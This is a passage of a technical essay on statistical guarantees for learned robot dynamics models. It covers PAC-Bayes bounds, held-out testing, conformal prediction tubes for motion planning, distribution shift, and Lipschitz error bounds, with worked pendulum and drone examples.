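The first difference is the loss. Squared error is bounded only if the engineer clips the output and the true states are bounded, as they are for the pendulum. Otherwise the engineer needs a limit on the tails, a moment or the variance of the loss, and the recording alone cannot establish that limit. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive versions of the theorem for these cases. *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024) proves good rates for deep networks on dependent data, but its theorems exclude squared loss with Gaussian noise, the textbook model of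 a noisy machine.

Distance and squared distance are convex losses, so the loss of an average prediction is at most the average loss of the individual predictions. A PAC-Bayes bound on networks with random weights therefore also holds for the single model that outputs their mean prediction. This is an advantage of regression over classification, where a vote among the random networks has no such guarantee.

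The other difference is that the samples are dependent. A recording of 100,000 steps with a mixing time of 500 gives only about 200 samples when counted in blocks, so the description-length bound stays below the ceiling only for models of fewer than about 570 bits. One remedy is to use the fresh noise at each step, as single-trajectory theory does. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Huang and Michailidis, 2026) takes this approach in a PAC-Bayes analysis of linear systems.

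Another approach is to include the mixing time in the bound. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) do this for the return of a policy in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. The number of trajectories their bound requires grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discount $\gamma$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for an earlier bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 100 and 100 million. They estimate the mixing time from how quickly correlations in the rewards and states die out. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, so they start with a high estimate and keep the largest one so far.

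### Paying only for the correction

The prior is the most important choice an engineer controls. Dziugaite and Roy centred theirs on the random initial weights. For a drone, a prior of that kind would not favour models that obey Newton's laws. A prior centred on a physics model or simulator is far better, because the bound then penalises only how much the trained model differs from it.

A bound on the particular trained network has worked for a language model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model and counted only the change from the published base model towards the bound's complexity term. They trained a large adjustment without restriction, trained a tiny one to imitate it, and rounded the tiny one's parameters to five levels. With 440,000 to 2.5 million independent prompts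 per task, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The guarantee does not cover the larger model that the compressed one imitates.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, show the effect of the prior when there is very little data. They searched for an instruction that makes a language model detect hate speech, and used the probability that a language model assigns to the instruction as the prior. The bound on the error rate was 0.88 when the prior model had no context and 0.47 when it first read a sentence describing the task. Part of the improvement came from testing on more examples. With the same 160 examples, the first bound would be 0.73. The bounds of 0.73 and 0.47 match the printed theorem only if its last term is halved. With the full term they are about 1.05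 and 0.61, so the better prior turns a vacuous bound into a weak one.

Knowing the physics could make the penalty much smaller for the triple pendulum. Suppose an engineer knows the equations of motion but not the three masses, three lengths and three friction coefficients, and fits these nine numbers to 10 bits each. The description takes 90 bits, or about 62 nats. With 150 trajectories and the loss ceiling of 8, the penalty is about 3.7, compared with at least 75 for the network under the norm-based bound.

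Known physics can also lower the maximum loss. If the engineer is sure that the equations with rough initial constants always predict the next state to within 0.25, the engineer can clip every network prediction to within 0.25 of theirs. The loss then never exceeds 0.5, and the penalty falls to about 0.23. This is still of little use, because the rough equations already guarantee an error of at most 0.25. But with 1,500 trajectories and a training loss near zero, the sharper form of the theorem gives a bound of about 0.02, which is smaller than the error of the best network that Stamouli and colleagues trained.

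Drag near the ground or a flexible payload may need a learned correction with more than nine numbers. A correction with 100 weights rounded to five levels takes about 230 bits, and under the same conditions its bound at 1,500 trajectories is about 0.05. Rounding is harder in regression than in classification because every change in the weights changes the prediction, whereas a small change in a classifier's output usually doesn't change the label. Göring and colleagues found that the final layer was the fragile part even in a classifier. When they added slight random noise to all of a network's weights, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67 per cent, while the neighbour rule on its hidden layer still got 84 per cent right.

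The prior must also be independent of the recording used in the bound, so the simulator cannot have been tuned on the same flights. The 0.25 limit on the physics model's error must hold on every state the recording could contain, including those with gusts and contacts.

### How many bounds for dynamics has anyone computed?

Researchers have computed very few such bounds for learned dynamics models, and most of the bounds computed in related work concern a policy's behaviour rather than a model's predictions. A 2026 review, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, describes PAC-Bayes bounds in robotics as a way to certify that a policy will work in environments it has not encountered. Zitouni and colleagues computed certificates for simulated walking and running robots that tightened during training, and for one robot the certificate became informative within 100,000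 steps. Each certificate is a lower bound on the policy's return and does not involve a transition model.

*PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds a controller's quadratic cost without clipping the cost. The bound's penalty contains the terms $\lambda B_c/(2n)$ and $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ comes from a preset list and $B_c$ takes the place of the $C^2/4$ that a loss with ceiling $C$ would have. Because the theory covers unstable systems, $B_c$ has to account for worst-case growth and can be large, though it can stay moderate for some stable systems.

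For models that predict, Eringis and colleagues' bound for stable recurrent networks was below their threshold of 1 on a simulated system with two hidden states, but always predicting zero would have had a lower error than the bound guaranteed. Huang and Michailidis learn a prior from many related linear systems and update it with a short recording from a new one. The divergence of the updated distribution from the prior has an exact formula. If the new recording makes every entry of a six-by-six matrix ten times as precise as it was under the prior, the divergence is about 83, or less if the new system is so similar to the old ones that little needs adjusting. The bounds they computed were moderate for stable systems and much looser for strongly unstable ones.

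The closest result for neural networks is *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, October 2026), which learns a model of a machine while a known controller keeps it stable. The model wraps a copy of that controller around a trainable network, which need only be stable. Under mild conditions on the controller, the models built this way are exactly the systems that the controller stabilises. The machine itself may be unstable, so the method covers systems that the stability-based bounds for recurrent models exclude. Each sample is a whole trajectory, which removes the problem of dependence but makes samples scarce. With an informative prior over the network's parameters and little data, the paper reports a non-vacuous bound on the expected prediction loss and less overfitting than ordinary training.

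That guarantee covers data collected under the same controller, but a planner changes the controller. Nobody seems to have computed any non-vacuous bound for a deep transition model trained on real recordings of a machine with as many state variables as the drone.

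## Why not simply test the model on held-out trajectories?

Testing is the better way to certify a network that already exists. Held-out trajectories, which are recordings not used in training, give a far smaller bound on the pendulum network's expected loss than the norm-based theorem did, and the formula contains neither the number of weights nor the state dimension. But the bound holds only for the conditions tested, and someone must pay to collect the data before it can be computed.

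### One network, chosen before the test

The network was fixed before anyone saw the held-out trajectories, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it without a union bound. With the pendulum's loss capped at 8, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is the measured loss plus 0.80 for 150 held-out trajectories, or plus 0.10 for 10,000. Stamouli and colleagues measured a loss of 0.027 on 10,000 trajectories, which gives a bound of about 0.125, while their norm-based penalty was about 80. Their method set the width at 65 units using only the training data, so that choice does not weaken the test.

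The added term would still be 0.10 for a network with ten million weights. The state dimension can affect it only through the ceiling, because the largest possible distance between two states grows like the square root of the number of variables if each has the same range. The horizon does not affect it as long as the outputs are clipped, so the term stays at 0.10 for 50-step rollouts under the recorded actions, although the measured loss will be larger.

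### Using the variance

The losses of a good pendulum network mostly stay near 0.03, far below the ceiling of 8, and the empirical Bernstein inequality takes advantage of this. For $n$ held-out trajectories with average loss $\hat L_{\text{test}}$ and sample variance $s^2$, it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(f) \le \hat L_{\text{test}}(f) + s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7C\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

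The ceiling $C$ appears only in the last term, which shrinks like $1/n$. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 0.03, which is a guess.

| Held-out trajectories | Added by Hoeffding | Added by empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

Adding no more than the measured loss of 0.027 takes about 2,700 trajectories with the variance and about 130,000 without it.

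With only 150 trajectories, no formula can give a very tight bound without outside knowledge. An event that happens in slightly under 2 per cent of trajectories has a 5 per cent chance of never occurring in 150. If the loss were 8 whenever the event happened, the event would add about 0.16 to the expected loss, so a valid 95 per cent bound cannot fall much below that. If a physics model guarantees that the loss stays below 0.5, as in the clipping example of the previous section, the empirical Bernstein term at 150 trajectories drops to about 0.036.

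### A tube around the predicted path

A planner needs to know how far the real path may stray from the predicted one. A bound on the average loss does not give this distance, but conformal prediction does, with very little mathematics.

1. Run the model on each of the 150 held-out trajectories and record its score, the largest distance between predicted and true state at any step.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
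3. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For 95 per cent, $151 \times 0.95 = 143.45$, so this is the 144th. Call it $q$.
4. Draw a ball of radius $q$ around every predicted state of a new rollout. The balls form a tube.

Before anyone sees the scores, the new trajectory's score is equally likely to take any of the 151 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 144 places with probability 144/151, or 95.4 per cent, and the true path then stays inside the tube at every step. This result requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 151 trajectories is equally probable. It holds without an upper bound on the loss or any assumption about the network.

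Each trajectory gives one score, so dependence between its steps does not invalidate the guarantee. Scoring every step separately and adding up the failure probabilities would be wasteful, because a 50-step tube would then need 99.9 per cent coverage at each step, which takes at least 999 trajectories.

The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, the sets of held-out trajectories used to fix $q$. With 150 trajectories, coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. Using the 148th score instead of the 144th gives 98 per cent confidence that the tube from the calibration set at hand has at least 95 per cent coverage. Neither choice limits how large the error is on trajectories that leave the tube.

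### Tubes for learned dynamics in planning

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses such a tube in a motion planner. Its main example is a simulated drone with six state variables that moves in a plane. A network trained on noiseless data predicts the drone's next state, but the real system is noisy. Each sample is a whole planning problem, with a start, a goal and five random obstacles. The method enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by $q$, so any plan that then works in the model also works on the real system whenever the true path stays in the tube.

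The planner could still favour plans on which the model is wrong. The score for a problem is therefore the largest deviation over all control sequences that solve the problem in the model. Nobody can run every such sequence, so Natraj and colleagues ran ten per problem on 100 calibration problems, and the proof does not strictly cover a plan outside the ten. In the test, though, every plan the method returned at a requested 90 per cent reached the goal without a collision, against about 55 per cent for the same planner without the tube. These figures leave out problems for which the planner found no plan after tightening.

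Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a dynamics model and a policy together and then certify the pair. They calibrate on 1,000 trajectories under the final policy and check on 2,000 new ones whether the tube touches an unsafe state. The bound on the probability of staying safe is

$$\Big(\text{share of safe tubes} - \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

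With $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is at most 0.83, even if all 2,000 tubes are safe. On a cart balancing a pole, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the policies they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20. The same formula applies to one of their test systems with 72 state dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the tube covers the true path with probability $1-\alpha$ from every starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. This is easy to fix by adding up the failure probabilities, which requires only average coverage and gives about 0.82 in the same best case.

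A policy can have a safety certificate without being useful. Two of the rival methods had long guaranteed horizons on the drone tasks because their drones barely moved.

For world models that predict in a learned representation, researchers use conformal prediction mainly to set thresholds in safety filters, which override a robot's action when they predict a failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrate a threshold on the model's uncertainty so that the filter steers a robot arm away from situations unlike the training data. A threshold cannot recover information that the encoder discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one representation, in which case the filter must treat them alike. Keeping accepted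 failures rare therefore means refusing some safe actions.

### What a test result does not cover

A guarantee from held-out trajectories holds only for the distribution that produced them, and a new controller changes which states occur. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who reacts to it. They wanted tubes that contain 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths. When the car's plan changed, a tube calibrated only once contained almost none of them. Recalibrating after every change also failed in the early rounds, because each tube was based on the pedestrian's reaction to the previous plan.

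Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee even when the distribution stays the same. If an engineer compares eight networks on the same 10,000 trajectories and keeps the best, the union bound must again cover eight candidates, which raises the Hoeffding term from 0.10 to 0.13. Repeated tuning weakens the guarantee further. If the engineer modifies the network 100 times and keeps each change only if the test loss falls, the 100 yes-or-no answers could have led to any of $2^{100}$ networks, so the worst-case term is about 0.48.

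Testing also uses up data. Ten thousand pendulum trajectories contain only 42 minutes of motion, but collecting them takes 10,000 restarts. An engineer who has 150 trajectories and holds out 50 can train on only two thirds of them and still has to add 1.4 to the measured loss. Retraining on all 150 afterwards would probably give a better network, but that network would have no certificate.

### Remedies for a change in distribution

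The most direct remedy is to collect new test data under the final controller, as Ma and colleagues do. This requires running an uncertified controller many times, which may be practical and safe in a simulator but not with a drone near people.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues widen the tube instead. If the plan changes by a distance $\Delta$, the other agent's path changes by at most $\beta\Delta$, so the new radius is $q + \beta\Delta$. The new plan in turn depends on the new radius. They resolve this circle by assuming that the plan changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in radius, which yields a combined factor $\kappa$. When the measured $q$ is below the current radius $r$, the next radius is

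$$\frac{q + \kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

A simulation with five other drones started from a deliberately large radius of 8 metres, with $\kappa = 0.6$. The first measurement was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was $(1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres, and by the fifth update it was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above 90 per cent throughout. The method assumes a safe first radius and a known $\beta$, which comes from Lipschitz constants and tends to grow with the horizon, as rollout errors do.

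Another approach gives more weight to calibration points near the planned state. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, use weights $w_i$ that shrink with distance and, after normalisation to $\tilde w_i$, guarantee a coverage of at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the score distributions before and after swapping calibration point $i$ with the test point. They assume that the distribution of the model's errors changes smoothly across states and actions, so that $d_i$ is small for nearby points. Nobody measures how smoothly it changes, so the size of the last term is unknown for a real machine.

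The weighting also works only with enough neighbours. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.1/15 per step, which makes the tube infinitely wide unless the unnormalised weights add up to at least 149. Replanning weakens the guarantee too, because each new plan adds its own failure probability. At 0.1/15 per plan, the lower bound on the probability of success reaches zero after 150 plans, even without any distribution shift.

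In their simulations the method still helped. A drone with 12 state variables reached its goal in 8 of 10 runs through a region missing from the training data, compared with 4 of 10 for a planner without tubes. But when a simulated car entered unfamiliar territory, the errors initially fell outside the predicted set and returned to it only as new measurements came in.

Another option is to adapt during operation, but this may come without a guarantee. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts a safety filter using the prediction errors observed so far, and reports better safety in simulation and on hardware. According to the paper, the method is reactive and provides no formal guarantee, and safety filtering can itself break exchangeability if the calibration recordings contain no recovery manoeuvres.

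### Bounds that hold at every state

A stability proof needs a limit on the largest error in a region, which neither a mean nor a 95 per cent tube supplies. One way to get it from data is to assume that the error changes gradually. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the model's error, $b$ the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and $e$ the largest error on the training points. Moving from a training point to a new one changes the error by at most $L$ times the distance, so everywhere in the region

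$$\text{error} \le L\,b + e .$$

The planner then keeps the system inside the region where this holds. For a system with two state variables and 9,000 training points, the bound was 0.215 and the largest deviation from the plan in 70 runs was 0.199. With a planner that ignored the region, the system deviated by as much as 15.

The bound still depends on the state dimension through $b$. For a simulated drone with six state variables and six controls, Knuth and colleagues used nine million training points, which is fewer than four per axis in 12 dimensions. Halving the spacing would take 4,096 times as many points. Their bound of 0.134 was useful because the model was accurate enough to make $L$ small. Their feedback controller also requires as many controls as state variables, and an ordinary four-motor drone has fewer.

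The constant $L$ is also an estimate. Knuth and colleagues sample many pairs of points, record the steepest slope in each batch and extrapolate to the steepest possible slope. The extrapolation is exact only in the limit of very large batches. The method also requires a deterministic system, because noise could produce two different outcomes from the same input, which would imply an infinite slope. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) derives the constant for its obstacle-avoidance example from the simulated system's equations, which an engineer modelling an unknown system does not have. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), Mathiesen, Laurenti and colleagues formally prove error bounds and treat the error as a bounded disturbance. This approach suits networks that approximate known equations.

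*Neural Barriers* (2026) combines the two kinds of bound. If two successive state predictions are within $q$ of the truth with a probability given by a conformal test, the error of a learned disturbance estimate is at most $L/2 + (L_h + 2)q$ with the same probability. $L$ limits how fast the estimation error can change during one time step, and $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of the learned estimate. More accurate predictions reduce the second term but not $L/2$.

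A controller built on any such bound shares its weaknesses. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that its stability guarantee is deterministic if the bound on model error is certain, but holds only with high probability if the bound does.

### Where theory is still needed

Testing a network on held-out trajectories measures its error but does not show how much training data a better network would need. Suppose the pendulum network's loss must fall from 0.027 to 0.01. This takes about 400 training trajectories if the loss shrinks like $1/n$, and about 1,100 if it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. At the noise-free worst-case rate for Lipschitz functions of six variables, $n^{-1/6}$, it takes about 58,000. Training on subsets of the data and testing each network shows the trend so far, but extrapolating to larger $n$ requires a theory of the trend's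 shape. The theorems are useful here for their rates, because their constants are too loose for such a forecast.

Theory can also help to choose a model class when data are scarce. The penalty of Stamouli and colleagues picked the network width with the lowest expected loss without holding out any trajectories. If the losses again have a standard deviation of 0.03, holding out 30 of the 150 trajectories would have given each measured loss a standard error of about 0.005, while the eight networks' losses differed by only roughly 0.01. The advantage is modest because engineers can rotate the held-out part and average the results, and because the penalty's ranking depends on how the weights happen to be scaled.

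Exploration depends on theory the most. To decide where to collect data next, an agent needs the set of models consistent with its data, and testing one model does not provide that set. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent keeps such a set and only follows policies that stay safe under every model in it. The proof that the learning phase ends after a bounded number of rounds assumes Lipschitz continuity and relies on a guarantee that the true system stays in the set. Like uniform convergence, that guarantee has to cover many models at once.

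A held-out test also does not show why training worked. It would just as readily certify a lookup table or a network that memorised its recording, if the held-out loss was low. The certificate therefore gives no reason to expect a wider network, a longer recording or a different machine to work equally well, and each needs its own test.
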